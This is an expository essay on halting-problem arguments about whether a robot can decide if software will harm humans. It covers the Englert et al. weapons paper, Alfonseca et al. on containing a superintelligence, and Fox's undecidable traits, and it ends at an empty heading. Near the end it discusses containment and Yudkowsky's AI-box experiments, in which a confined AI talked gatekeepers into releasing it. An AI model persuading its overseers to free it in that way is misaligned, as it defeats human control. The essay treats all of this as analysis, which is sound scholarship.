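# Can a lethal autonomous robot decide whether its own software will harm humans? The halting-problem argument

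## The question and the computer science behind it

A lethal autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A computer controls it by running a program, a text in a programming language that determines how the weapon responds to its sensor readings. Suppose an inspector wants to know, before the weapon goes into use, whether this program will ever do some specified harmful thing, such as fire on a vehicle that carries a red cross. She has the complete text of the program and as much time as she likes. Is there a method that always gives her the right answer, for this program and for any other that a manufacturer might deliver? Could a robot carry out the method, even on its own software? The harm problem is to decide whether a given program will ever perform a specified harmful act. The best-known argument that no algorithm solves it for every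 program goes back to results in mathematical logic from 1936.

The question had practical importance in the early 2010s. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin had published *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* in 2009, and Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, cite his book for the proposal to write rules of conduct such as the laws of war into a weapon's control software. The hope was that such robots would outdo human soldiers morally as well as physically. Englert and colleagues also mention two groups that pressed for a ban, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. They count among the calls for restriction a report that Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote for the Human Rights Council in April 2013.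 Their own article (the Darmstadt paper, after the university where they worked) argues from the halting problem that nobody could guarantee a reliably law-abiding robot, even in principle. Judging that argument requires a little theory of computation, which is not especially hard but is easy to misquote.

### Programs and machines

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that someone could follow without insight or luck. This rough description is good enough for giving an example of an algorithm, but proving that *no* algorithm does a certain job requires a more precise definition, because the proof has to cover every possible algorithm.

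In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) supplied the more precise notion. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. It scans one square at a time. A finite table of rules determines, for each combination of state and scanned symbol, what the machine writes, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. One of Turing's examples has four rules: print 0 and move right; move right again; print 1 and move right; move right again and return to the first rule. On a blank tape, this machine prints 0 and 1 alternately forever.

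The tape has no end, and there is no limit on the number of steps. Both assumptions are there to keep the definition from being too narrow, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*: a task should not count as uncomputable merely because the memory or the time ran out. They also make negative results strong. If a machine with an endless tape cannot do a job, then no computer that anyone builds can do it either. (The programs under examination get an endless tape as well, though, and this will matter when the program in question runs on a small computer inside a weapon.)

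According to the Church–Turing thesis, there is a Turing machine for every algorithm in the informal sense. Nobody can strictly prove the thesis, since it equates an informal idea with a formal one. The evidence for it is that several people, including Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, independently defined computability in quite different terms, and all the definitions cover the same functions. Nor has anyone found a counterexample. Turing machines with several tapes, or with a two-dimensional one, compute nothing that the simple kind cannot, and Englert and colleagues add that the same holds for every known digital computer, for networks of them and for standard quantum computers. Turing was analysing a human clerk with pencil and paper. The claim that no physical device could do more is a separate thesis, which researchers still argue about, but it doesn't matter here because the inspector's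 tools are ordinary digital computers.

The argument also requires that a program can take another program as input. This is possible because a program is a text, and every compiler does it. In 1936 Turing made the idea exact by coding a machine's rule table as a whole number. The machine that alternates between 0 and 1, for example, becomes 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317. He then described a universal machine that, given the coded table of any other machine at the start of its tape, computes whatever that machine computes. A program can also take its own text as input.

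### Decidable and undecidable questions

A yes-or-no question about infinitely many cases is decidable if one algorithm answers every case correctly in finite time, and undecidable if no algorithm does. For example, "Is the number *n* prime?" is decidable. An algorithm still qualifies if it needs a billion years for some cases. The terms apply to the whole set of cases because any single case has a fixed answer, so either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which.

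A counting argument shows that undecidable questions exist. Every algorithm is a finite text, so one could arrange all algorithms in a single numbered list. Georg Cantor's diagonal argument shows that there are too many yes-or-no questions about finite texts to fit in such a list. Most of these questions therefore have no algorithm that answers them, as Englert and colleagues point out. The counting argument does not produce an interesting example of an undecidable question, but the halting problem is one.

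### The halting problem

The halting problem is the question of whether a program *p* ever stops when it runs on an input *x*. Programmers face this question whenever a computer freezes and they wonder whether to keep waiting. Turing's proof dealt with a related question, whether a machine will go on printing digits forever, and the halting version came later. To prove that the halting problem is undecidable, one assumes a solution exists and derives a contradiction.

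1. Suppose that there is a program H which solves the halting problem. H takes the text of any program *p* together with any input *x*. It always finishes, and it returns "yes" if *p* stops on *x* and "no" if *p* does not.
2. Use H to write a second program, D. The input to D is the text of some program *p*. D first runs H on the pair (*p*, *p*), which yields H's verdict on whether *p* stops when its input is its own text. If the verdict is "yes", D goes into an endless loop. If the verdict is "no", D stops.
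3. D is an ordinary program. Apart from H, it needs only a way to copy its input, one branch and one loop. So D has a text, and someone can run D on that text.
4. Suppose that D, with its own text as input, stops. D stops only after a "no" from H, and this "no" meant that D does not stop on its own text. H was wrong.
5. Suppose instead that D, with its own text as input, runs for ever. H always finishes, so D must be in its endless loop, and D enters the loop only after a "yes". This "yes" meant that D stops on its own text. H was wrong again.

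One of the two must happen, and H gives a false answer either way. So there is no such program as H.

The steps above turn any proposed solution H into a program D on which H fails. Englert and colleagues list three ways it can fail: it may predict that D stops when D runs forever, predict that D runs forever when D stops, or give no answer at all. In the last case D waits forever for H's answer, so the correct answer is that D does not stop, and H has not given that answer. Adding the correct answer for D to H does not solve the problem, because the result is a new program with a new D of its own. Every candidate in fact fails on infinitely many cases. If it failed on only finitely many, a table of corrections could repair them all, and the repaired program would be the solution that the proof rules out.

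D is a contrived program, built to defeat one particular H. The proof does not show how often a good H would fail on programs people write for other purposes.

### Waiting for a program to stop

The obvious way to find out whether a program stops is to run it and wait. If it does stop, even after a million steps, this method will eventually confirm it. But if the program never stops, the observer waits forever and can never tell by watching whether it will stop later. The halting problem is therefore semi-decidable, meaning that an algorithm can eventually confirm every "yes" case but may run forever on a "no" case.

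A short program could go through all positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and all exponents *n* from 3 upwards, stopping only if it finds *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994 established that this program never stops. Nobody could have learned this by running it, on any computer or for any length of time.

No algorithm can work out from the text of every program a deadline after which, if the program is still running, it will run for ever. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, because one could compute the deadline, run the program until then, and see whether it had stopped. Nor can any algorithm eventually confirm every case in which a program runs for ever, for a reason that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* credits to the logician Emil Post. If there were such an algorithm, one could alternate its steps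 with those of the program itself. Either the program would stop or the algorithm would eventually confirm that it never does, so the halting problem would be decidable. Particular programs can still be proved never to stop, as the Fermat program can, but no single method finds the answer for all programs.

When the halting problem is applied to a weapon, the harmful act takes the place of halting. If a control program is harmful, a tester who runs it in simulation for long enough will find that out. This is true even when the harm depends on an unknown input, because she can cycle through the possible inputs, adding new ones and running the program a little further on each in every round, until one of the runs causes harm. If the program is harmless, she will keep testing forever. This is a problem for anyone who has to approve weapons, because they need to know that a program is harmless,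 and this method can never confirm it.

### Reduction

Once one question is known to be undecidable, others can be proved undecidable by reduction. A reduction mechanically translates one question into another that has the same answer, so solving the second would solve the first.

For example, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever print a given symbol, say #. Suppose there were such an algorithm. For any program *p* and input *x*, we can write a program *q* that runs *p* on *x* and, if *p* stops, prints # and stops too. We first rename the symbols in *p* if necessary, so that *p* itself never uses #. Then *q* prints # exactly when *p* stops on *x*. Writing *q* is mechanical and doesn't require knowing whether *p* stops. Applying the algorithm to *q* would therefore tell us whether *p* stops on *x*, which would solve the halting problem, and no algorithm can do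 that.

The translation has to go *from* the halting problem *to* the new question, a direction that is easy to get backwards. A translation the other way would show only that the new question is no harder than the halting problem, which is also true of many easy questions.

Turing had already proved the printing question undecidable in 1936, by a different argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Post reduced it in 1947 to an algebra problem about strings of symbols, which showed that undecidable problems also occur outside the study of machines.

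### Rice's theorem

Reductions of this kind often work, and Rice (1953) proved the general result behind them in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. In its usual modern form, the theorem concerns the function a program computes, which maps each input to its output and is undefined wherever the program never finishes. A property of such functions is non-trivial if some program computes a function that has it and some program computes a function that lacks it. Rice's theorem is that every non-trivial property is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm determines, for every program, whether that program's function has the property.

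The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. Suppose the function computed by a program that never produces output lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Because the property is non-trivial, there is some program *a* whose function has it. Given any program *p* and input *x*, we can write a program *q* that runs *p* on *x*, discards the result, and then runs *a* on *q*'s own input. If *p* stops on *x*, *q* computes the same function as *a* and so has the property. If *p* never stops, *q* never produces output and so lacks the property. An algorithm that detected the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

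So no algorithm can tell for every program whether it adds two numbers correctly, or whether it finishes on every input. Rice stated the result for the set of all outputs that a program produces over all its inputs. In that form, he could also show that even among programs that finish on every input, no algorithm can tell in every case whether some input will lead to the output 7. He also remarked that special methods will exist for particular functions.

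The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it is longer than a thousand lines or contains a certain instruction, which can be checked by reading it. Questions with a fixed time limit are also decidable. One can find out whether a program stops within a thousand steps by running it for a thousand steps. Sometimes a feature of the text guarantees something about the program's behaviour. Englert and colleagues give the example of Pascal programs without "goto" statements or "while" loops, which always stop (strictly, one must also exclude "repeat" loops and recursion). But because halting is undecidable, any such test that never wrongly reports that a program stops must miss some programs that do.

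The harm problem depends on whether a program ever executes a certain instruction, which is a different kind of property from those of the program's text or the function it computes. The instruction can appear in the text without ever being executed, and two programs can compute the same function by different routes, only one of which executes it. Rice's theorem as stated therefore does not apply, and proving the question undecidable requires a reduction constructed for that purpose.

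## The Darmstadt argument: a robot that must judge a program

An armed robot can go wrong for many reasons that have nothing to do with computability. Its sensors may misidentify a tractor as a tank, or its programmers may have misread the law. Englert and colleagues wanted to exclude such causes and find a case in which the robot knows everything relevant and one of its two options is clearly right, yet no algorithm can always find that option. They work up to this case through four versions of the trolley problem, removing one ordinary source of failure at a time.

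### Four trolley scenarios

In the trolley problem, a standard thought experiment in moral philosophy, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. Someone at a switch can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person instead. People disagree about whether she should. The first scenario is this kind of choice between two evils. A robot at the switch may fail to find the right option simply because there isn't one.

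In the second scenario, one option is better, but which one depends on something that is still undetermined when the agent has to act, so more intelligence would not help. In the third scenario, the facts are fixed but the agent doesn't know all of them, and better sensors might supply the missing ones.

A human at the switch would face the same dilemma, the same undetermined future and the same gaps in her knowledge, and nobody concludes from this that humans are incapable of moral behaviour. So Englert and colleagues need a fourth scenario, with one right choice that is already determined and with all the information available.

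### The engineer and the switch

A railway wants to install an automatic control while repairing a rusted switch. The engineer who built the control is a known villain who claims to have repented. She may have written the software to send a trolley, at some point, onto a track that workers have closed for renovation. But she delivers the unit in person and hands over the complete source code.

The story has three versions. In the first, a human detains the engineer until he has checked by hand whether her code avoids sending a trolley onto a closed track for every possible input. In the second, a robot takes over this job and decides whether to detain her and for how long. In the third, the robot has the same job, but the engineer also promises that her software runs in linear time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows at most in proportion to the length of its input.

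Englert and colleagues then define moral behaviour for the robot. It must eventually release the engineer and let her install the control if the control works as it should, and keep her in custody if the code is malicious.

This stipulation deliberately takes most of the ethics out of the problem, so nobody has to weigh one life against five. Motherboard's article *Does the Halting Problem Mean No Moral Robots* reintroduces this dilemma by retelling the story as if the switch software had to choose between five innocents and one. In the original scenario, even a robot with flawless moral principles still has to find out whether a certain program will ever do a certain thing. In this respect the argument differs from a later one by Passamonti (2024), who uses the halting problem to argue that machines that infer their principles from the bottom up cannot reproduce human moral reasoning at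 all.

The robot also has all the relevant information. The program's text is finite and determines what the program does on every input, and therefore whether the engineer is guilty or innocent. The robot lacks only a method for working out the answer from that text.

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021), in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, call the problem "somewhat special" because the robot's duty depends on the halting problem for another agent's program. That seems fair, since Englert and colleagues took an undecidable question and attached a moral duty to it. One such case refutes the claim that a robot could always find the right option when there is one, but it shows little about how many moral questions have this form.

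Without the engineer's promise of linear time, undecidability would follow from the same kind of reduction as for printing the symbol #. The engineer could deliver software that first runs some program *p* on an input *x* and sends the trolley onto the closed track if *p* ever stops. But a railway could reject this software without knowing whether *p* stops, because if *p* never stops, the control hangs and never sets the switch. The promise excludes such software. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann similarly point out that robot programs, unlike those of classical computability theory, always produce some action in finite time.

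The promise rules out software that hangs, so on any given input the robot can run the software to the end and see where the trolley goes. Englert and colleagues show in their Proposition 10 that the robot's job is still impossible.

### Proposition 10 and its proof

Proposition 10 concerns a program *A*, a marked instruction in *A*, and a whole number *c* such that *A* finishes on every input of *n* binary digits within *c·n* + *c* steps. According to the proposition, it is undecidable whether *A* executes the marked instruction on at least one input.

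The robot has to find out whether the harmful command is dead code, which is an instruction that no input ever reaches. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann note the familiar result that no algorithm can do this for programs in general. It remains impossible even when every program the algorithm examines is guaranteed to finish quickly (Proposition 10).

The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. For any program *B* and input *y*, one can write switch software *A* that is malicious if *B* stops on *y* and innocent if it does not. *A* contains *B* and *y* as fixed parts of its text and works as follows.

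1. *A* receives a string of binary digits and takes note only of its length, *n*. It makes no difference which digits they are.
2. *A* simulates the first *n* steps of *B* on input *y*.
3. If *B* stops during these *n* steps, *A* jumps to the marked instruction, carries it out and finishes. In the formal proof this instruction is just a command to stop. In the story it sends the trolley onto the closed track.
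4. If *B* is still running after *n* steps, *A* finishes at a different line and never touches the marked instruction.

If *B* stops on *y* after *t* steps, then *A* reaches the marked instruction on every input with at least *t* digits. If *B* never stops on *y*, then *A* does not reach the marked instruction on any input. So some input triggers the harmful command if and only if *B* stops on *y*.

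One can write *A* mechanically, without knowing whether *B* stops. Anyone with a robot that always judged such software correctly could therefore solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program stops, she would write *A* around it, present *A* to the robot as switch software, and see whether the robot judges it malicious. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so no such robot exists.

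The proof must also show that *A* itself runs in linear time. *A* simulates only *n* steps, but it must also count them, and careless counting could take too long. Englert and colleagues therefore use a fast counter from Martin Fürer's *Data structures for distributed counting* (1984), which stores a whole number with some redundancy so that a machine can raise or lower it by 1 from many different places. With this counter, the simulation takes at most *c·n* + *c* steps for some constant *c*.

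A machine with several tapes does not need a special counter. *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines* (Gajser, 2013) uses a similar construction in which the machine keeps count with its input. It moves one square along the input for each step it simulates, and the simulation ends when the input runs out. On an input of *n* digits this takes *n* + 1 steps, which is about the minimum for a program that reads its whole input.

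So the engineer's promise is true, and the robot loses nothing by relying on it. Logicians call this a promise problem. Someone guarantees that every case satisfies a certain condition, so how an algorithm behaves on other cases doesn't matter. The problem in Proposition 10 is undecidable even with this guarantee.

In practice the robot would have to trust the engineer's promise, because it could not check that either. Gajser proves this by making the machine loop forever when the simulated program stops, instead of carrying out a marked instruction. The machine then keeps to its time limit exactly when the simulated program never stops, so no algorithm can tell for every machine with several tapes whether it finishes within *c·n* + *c* steps.

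The proposition has a small gap because Englert and colleagues refer only to "a Turing machine", and the result fails for machines with a single tape that also holds the input. Speed matters here, and additional tapes let a machine compute some things faster. Gajser gives an algorithm that turns any one-tape machine with a known linear time limit into an equivalent finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of states and no other memory. The robot could first alter the engineer's machine so that it answers "yes" when it reaches the marked instruction and "no" when it finishes anywhere else. It could then convert the altered machine into an automaton and trace the routes between the states to see whether any input leads to a "yes". The promise would therefore make the harm problem decidable for one-tape machines. This exception does not help the robot in the story, because railway software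 is not written for one-tape Turing machines and ordinary computers can count and simulate at the same time without slowing down.

### A trap at step 5,000

Suppose that *B* stops on *y* at step 5,000 and the robot does not know this. On every input of up to 4,999 digits, *A* finds that *B* is still running, so *A* finishes harmlessly. There are 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ − 1 such inputs, a number with 1,506 digits. The robot could test them all without seeing anything wrong. On any input of 5,000 digits or more, the trolley goes onto the closed track.

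The input can represent everything the track sensors have reported so far. If the sensors deliver one digit a minute, the switch works perfectly for about three and a half days after installation and then sends a trolley into the workers. The passage of time alone triggers the harm, whatever the sensors report.

A clever robot would read the source code, notice that only the length of the input matters, and test a single input of a million digits instead of all the short ones. This would expose the trap at step 5,000 and any other trap within the first million steps. If *c* is 10, the test takes about ten million steps, which a modern computer can run quickly. But the engineer could have chosen a *B* that stops at step five billion, or one that never stops, and both would behave the same way in this test. The robot also can't always calculate how long the input needs to be, because it would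 need to know the deadline by which *B* must stop if it stops at all, and no algorithm can calculate that deadline for every program.

The example also shows why the promise of linear time helps so little. It limits the length of each run. With *c* equal to 10, a run on 5,000 digits ends within 50,010 steps, and the robot can then tell for certain what the software does on that input. The question is therefore decidable for any single input. But the robot must answer it for all inputs, and there are infinitely many. The promise ensures that each run ends promptly, but running the software on every input would still take forever.

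A robot can also learn about a program without testing it. If *B* is the program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, a robot with access to Wiles's proof could release the engineer. Proposition 10 rules out only an algorithm that succeeds with every program, whether the algorithm runs tests or searches for proofs.

### Guilty engineers and innocent ones

Like the tester of a weapon's program, the robot can eventually expose every malicious program by trying longer and longer inputs, but it can never establish by testing that a program is innocent, so an innocent engineer stays in her cell. Englert and colleagues call this "the indefinite detention of an innocent". The robot could avoid it by stopping the tests at some point and giving a verdict anyway, but then it will sometimes be wrong.

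The paper's standard of moral behaviour is quite lenient. The robot must keep a guilty engineer locked up, which it can do by testing forever without ever announcing that the program is malicious. It must eventually release an innocent engineer, but there is no deadline. No robot can meet even this standard. If one did, its releases would eventually confirm every innocent program, just as the tests eventually confirm every malicious one. Alternating between the two procedures, as in Post's argument about halting, would then decide every case, which Proposition 10 rules out.

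If the robot could reverse its decisions, it could release every engineer at once, continue testing, and rearrest an engineer if a test turned up a harmful input. Each innocent engineer would then be free for good, and each guilty one would end up in custody after at most one new arrest. The robot would eventually get every case right, although in many cases it could never confirm that it had. The stipulation excludes this strategy because it requires a guilty engineer to *remain* in custody. The requirement is reasonable, since her control may already have killed someone by the time she is rearrested. The impossibility therefore depends on the robot's decision being irreversible. Decisions to kill are also irreversible, so the step from railways to weapons is a natural one.

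### Drones and road convoys

Englert and colleagues make that step with a story about traffic. In the near future, computers drive all cars, buses and lorries. Neighbouring vehicles coordinate their speed and braking over Bluetooth so they can follow one another closely in virtual convoys. They also pass messages along to find other vehicles with similar destinations. Accidents have almost disappeared. Then entire convoys begin to crash for no apparent reason, killing hundreds of people. A radical wing of an aggrieved minority claims responsibility and says it manipulated the control software.

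The army wants to respond with autonomous drones that would patrol the roads, land on suspicious vehicles and check the autopilots' programs. If a program is malicious, and only then, the drone must use deadly force to stop the convoy that the program has taken over.

An autopilot can contain the same trap as the railway switch, with a crash as the marked instruction. Like the engineer's software, it also has to react promptly. By Proposition 10, no drone can determine for every possible autopilot whether it is malicious. Englert and colleagues conclude that any computer-controlled agent will in some cases fail to identify which of two options is morally right.

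The military version, however, is weaker than the railway version in one way. The railway robot holds the engineer unless it can establish her innocence, whereas the drone spares the convoy unless it can establish guilt, which testing can do. A drone could keep tracking the vehicle, try longer and longer inputs, and attack only once it found one that causes a crash. It would never attack an innocent convoy and, given unlimited time, would attack every malicious one. It would do the right thing in every case without solving the harm problem, because it would never have to declare a convoy innocent.

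A drone does not, however, have unlimited time. The convoy may crash while the tests are still running, or the drone may be needed elsewhere. But requiring a verdict changes the argument. If the drone must eventually finish its check and report a verdict, Proposition 10 applies and no drone will always be right. If it must report within, say, ten minutes, it will also fail on many programs that it could judge correctly in eleven. Undecidability can cause the drone to act wrongly only if there is a deadline or a duty to report, and the story mentions neither.

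In both stories a robot examines another machine's code. The robot at the railway judges the engineer's software, and the drone judges an autopilot. Neither checks whether its *own* software will harm anyone, and Englert and colleagues apply their result to a robot's own code only in a brief remark. This is easy to miss because a guarantee that robots will obey the law seems to depend mainly on what their own programs will do. The proof requires a robot that must judge any program it is given, whereas a robot's own software is one particular program, which its makers chose and could have written differently.

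### The argument as a list of premises

Englert and colleagues take their result to show that autonomous weapons cannot always act morally, even where a morally acceptable option exists, and they regard this as support for a ban. They allow that the cases in which a robot must fail might be rare. Their argument has one mathematical component, Proposition 10, and several assumptions that connect it with weapons. Stated separately, the assumptions are these:

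1. **Acting rightly can require knowing whether a program ever reaches a marked instruction.** In the two stories this is true by construction. The robot's duty is to release or hold, to spare or attack, and the right choice depends on nothing else.
2. **The program may be any program.** The proof builds the switch software around an arbitrary program *B*. If the robot only ever met software of some restricted kind, the proof would have to show that *A* can take that form.
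3. **The program's memory and inputs have no upper limit.** The trap may lie at any step, so *A* must be able to receive inputs of every length and have enough memory to simulate *B* for that many steps. If no input could be longer than a million digits, the robot could in principle try them all.
4. **The robot must answer every case, and correctly.** It may not abstain, go on testing forever, or treat every program that it cannot clear as malicious.
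5. **Nobody should build a weapon that must fail in some cases.** Premises 1 to 4 lead, with Proposition 10, to the conclusion that a robot with this task will fail somewhere. That this is a reason not to build it is a moral claim, and it needs an argument of its own.

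## Is "will harm humans" a property of a program?

In the railway example, the marked instruction is a switch setting that sends a trolley onto a closed track. The railway's rules never allow trains on that track, so the robot needn't check whether anyone is standing there or how fast the trolley is moving. Most kinds of harm aren't covered by such a simple rule. A marked instruction can represent harm in general only if someone gets hurt whenever the robot executes it and no one gets hurt otherwise.

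### A program that computes first and harms afterwards

A well-known argument about advanced AI treats harm the same way. Two years after the Darmstadt paper, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues asked in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) whether people could prevent a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human, from hurting anyone. They published the same proof in a journal in 2021, under the same title but with a slightly milder claim. The preprint's abstract called containment impossible in principle, while the journal abstract called "total containment" impossible in principle.

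In the halting-problem argument, a machine runs a program *R* on an input *D*, the state of the world, and acts on the result. The function Harm(*R*, *D*) returns "true" if running *R* on *D* will harm humans and "false" if it will not. Another function, Control(*R*, *D*), calls Harm, disables the program if Harm returns "true", and lets it run otherwise.

To show that no algorithm computes Harm, Alfonseca and colleagues write a program named HaltHarm that takes a Turing machine *T* and an input *I*, and runs *T* on *I*. If *T* stops, HaltHarm calls HarmHumans(), a routine that harms humans and finishes in a finite time. So HaltHarm harms someone exactly when *T* stops on *I*. Anyone with an algorithm for Harm could solve the halting problem by applying it to HaltHarm with the pair (*T*, *I*) as input.

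This reduction is simpler than the one behind Proposition 10 because it needs only one input. But HaltHarm may hang on that input, so a buyer could reject the program, just as the railway could reject switch software that might never finish.

Control as written calls Harm, so the proof directly rules out only this design. But the impossibility extends to any controller that always either allows or disables a program before it starts, and allows exactly the harmless ones. Such a controller's decision would show whether the program is harmful, so it would compute Harm even without calling it. The result does not extend to run-time monitors, which intervene after the program starts. Alfonseca and colleagues reach their conclusion about containment differently, by assuming that a superintelligent machine can run any program.

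They also claim that any solution would have to simulate *R* in isolation, but a checker can also reason about a program's text without running it. The proof doesn't depend on this claim.

### What the proof takes for granted

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine's language contains at least one explicit operation that harms humans, but they don't say what the operation is. In their definitions *D* is the state of the world, but in their proof it is the pair (*T*, *I*), a Turing machine and its input, which includes no people. HarmHumans() must therefore hurt someone whatever the state of the world, and it is hard to think of a real command to a motor or a loudspeaker that would.

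One can repair this by specifying the surroundings. Suppose the robot is an industrial press with a worker's hand under it, and HarmHumans() lowers the press. *D* now consists of *T*, *I* and a description of this scene. HaltHarm crushes the hand exactly when *T* stops, and the reduction works as before. The proof needs only one situation in which a particular command is sure to hurt someone, so harm's dependence on circumstances does not by itself make it decidable.

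The other assumption is that running *T* on *I* is harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues justify it by saying that "a Turing machine is isolated from the external world". A robot's processor is connected to motors, but HaltHarm can run *T* without giving it access to them or to anything else outside the computation. The halting problem is undecidable even for programs with this restriction.

Harm by omission is a harder case. Suppose HaltHarm controls a car that is approaching a pedestrian. If *T* stops, the program calls HarmHumans() and the car accelerates. If *T* never stops, the program never brakes, and the car still hits the pedestrian. The correct answer to Harm is "true" in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether *T* stops. The switch software that Englert and colleagues use avoids this problem because it always finishes promptly. A programmer could make it brake whenever it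 does not reach the marked instruction.

### The instruction and its effect

For a weapon, the obvious marked instruction is the command to fire. But the army that buys the weapon wants it to fire, so an inspector learns nothing by discovering that some input leads to this command. She needs to know what will be in front of the barrel when the weapon fires. Similarly, a motor command that is harmless in an empty field can be lethal in a crowd. The harm also depends on the machine the program controls, since a toy car and a tank can both receive the command to drive forward.

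Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, illustrates the problem with a robot whose only ethical rule is not to knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. One tower, which is red, belongs to someone who is absent, and the others belong to the operator. The robot correctly refuses an order to knock down the red tower. The operator then steers it into position with simple movement commands and tells it to go straight, and it drives into the red tower because nobody had told it what going straight would do there.

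A programmer could add the rule that going straight destroys a tower directly ahead. But the red tower might be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower might topple onto it. If the robot can also throw things or repaint towers, the programmer needs many more rules. Briggs connects this with the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which consequences of an action matter without going through all those that don't. He adds that a robotic weapon would be of little use if, during an enemy attack, it was computing millions of ways its operators might be misusing it.

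The operator in the story can also lie. He tells one version of the robot that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is green, and the robot believes him and drives into it. An improved version trusts its own sensors, so he claims that the owner has given him the red tower, and the robot drives into it again. The robot has broken its rule if he is lying but not if he is telling the truth, even though the program, the motor commands and the heap of cans on the floor are the same in both cases.

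Whether a program executes a marked instruction on a given input depends only on the program and the input. Whether it causes harm also depends on the robot's body, its surroundings and other people's acts, and sometimes on facts such as ownership that no sensor can detect. A question about harm can still be precise if it describes all these things as well as the program and specifies which surroundings count. Almost any robot that can move would hurt someone in at least one possible situation, so a checker that considered every possible situation would have to reject nearly all such robots.

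### Why Rice's theorem does not settle the matter

Besides their direct proof, Alfonseca and colleagues appeal to Rice's theorem. They state it for any property that some Turing machines have and others lack, and they give "harm humans" as an example. In this form the theorem is false, because having exactly ten states is such a property and can be checked by counting. Rice's theorem covers only properties of the function that a program computes, and harmful effects often depend on more than that function. Two drones with the same program compute the same function even if one flies over a field and the other over a crowd. A program that takes a minute to apply the brakes may compute the same function as one that takes a millisecond.

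Defining safety in terms of functions makes the theorem apply. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) defines an alignment property as a set of computable functions, on the grounds that safety concerns what a system does and not its source code. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) likewise judges an AI model by the outputs it gives for its inputs, and treats the definition of a "judge function", which is meant to capture human values, as a separate problem.

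Rice's theorem applies to safety in this sense, but safety in this sense may not be the same as the absence of harm. If the input were a complete description of the world, the input and output together might determine who gets hurt. A robot, however, receives only sensor readings, which can be the same whether or not a child is standing behind a parked car.

### Fox's traits

The physicist Matthew Fox develops the difference between a machine and the function it computes in more detail in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024). He defines a trait as any set of Turing machines. A trait is semantic if it depends only on the computed function, so machines that compute the same function either all have it or all lack it. Otherwise the trait is syntactic. Adding numbers correctly is a semantic trait, and having ten states is a syntactic one.

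By Rice's theorem, every semantic trait is undecidable unless all machines have it or none do. Some syntactic traits, such as having ten states, are decidable, while others, such as reaching a marked instruction, are undecidable.

Fox proves another condition under which a syntactic trait is undecidable. He divides the machines that have the trait into two parts. A machine is in the semantic part if every machine that computes the same function also has the trait, and in the syntactic part otherwise. The trait is undecidable if the semantic part is not empty and the syntactic part is finite but not empty. If an algorithm could decide the trait, it could be combined with a finite list of the machines in the syntactic part to decide the semantic part, which Rice's theorem rules out.

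Harm is unlikely to meet this condition, however. Anyone can add useless lines to a program in infinitely many ways without changing what it does. If one harmful program belongs to the syntactic part, its padded copies normally do too, which makes that part infinite. Fox's condition is then not met, and the trait may or may not be decidable.

Fox also shows that a trait is syntactic if every machine that has it must meet a computable time limit, because any machine can be slowed down without changing the function it computes. He suspects that intelligence and morality are traits of this kind. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, he argues, people would have been less willing to call it intelligent. His example for morality is a self-driving bus carrying twenty schoolchildren, which has less than a second to choose between going off a 400-metre bluff, hitting a cyclist, and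 colliding head-on with a car full of elderly people. If the program takes too long, the bus goes off the bluff.

### Does the direct reduction survive?

Fox concludes from this that Alfonseca and colleagues have not shown intelligence or containment to be undecidable. He is right about intelligence, because their argument there relies only on Rice's theorem. If intelligence requires speed, it is not a semantic property and the theorem does not apply.

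Fox says that Alfonseca and colleagues treat a machine as contained if its outputs never harm humans, which would make containment a semantic property. He proposes a stricter definition, under which the machine must also not leak dangerous information while it computes. For example, a machine might write a secret on its tape, erase it, and then produce a harmless output, but anyone watching the tape could read the secret. Containment in this sense is syntactic, so Fox considers it an open question whether it is decidable.

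But Alfonseca and colleagues prove their theorem about harm with HaltHarm, not Rice's theorem, so his objection does not apply to it. One can even adapt HaltHarm to his stricter definition. Suppose a program runs *T* on *I* and prints a secret if *T* stops. If *T* can run without writing anything secret on the tape, the program is contained exactly when *T* never stops. An algorithm that recognised contained machines would then solve the halting problem. The question remains open only for definitions under which ordinary computation counts as a leak.

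Adding a time limit does not make the question decidable either. Suppose a robot counts as moral only if it always responds within a certain time and never executes a marked instruction. This property is syntactic, so Rice's theorem does not apply. But the switch software in Proposition 10 always meets its time limit, and no algorithm can decide in general whether it ever executes the marked instruction. (For the one-tape machines Fox uses, this holds only if the limit grows faster than linearly.) Fox calls it somewhat good news that Rice's theorem cannot rule out an algorithm for recognising the machines we want, but it is good news only if no other proof rules one out.

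Fox expects containment to turn out undecidable, partly because of experiments in which the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a computer. Yudkowsky communicated with a human gatekeeper only by text chat, and in three of five experiments the gatekeeper let him out. The experiments are weak evidence for undecidability because they did not test whether an algorithm could recognise a dangerous program. They better illustrate how harm can depend on other people, since the text on the screen hurts nobody until the gatekeeper acts on it.

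### A drone that may never finish deliberating

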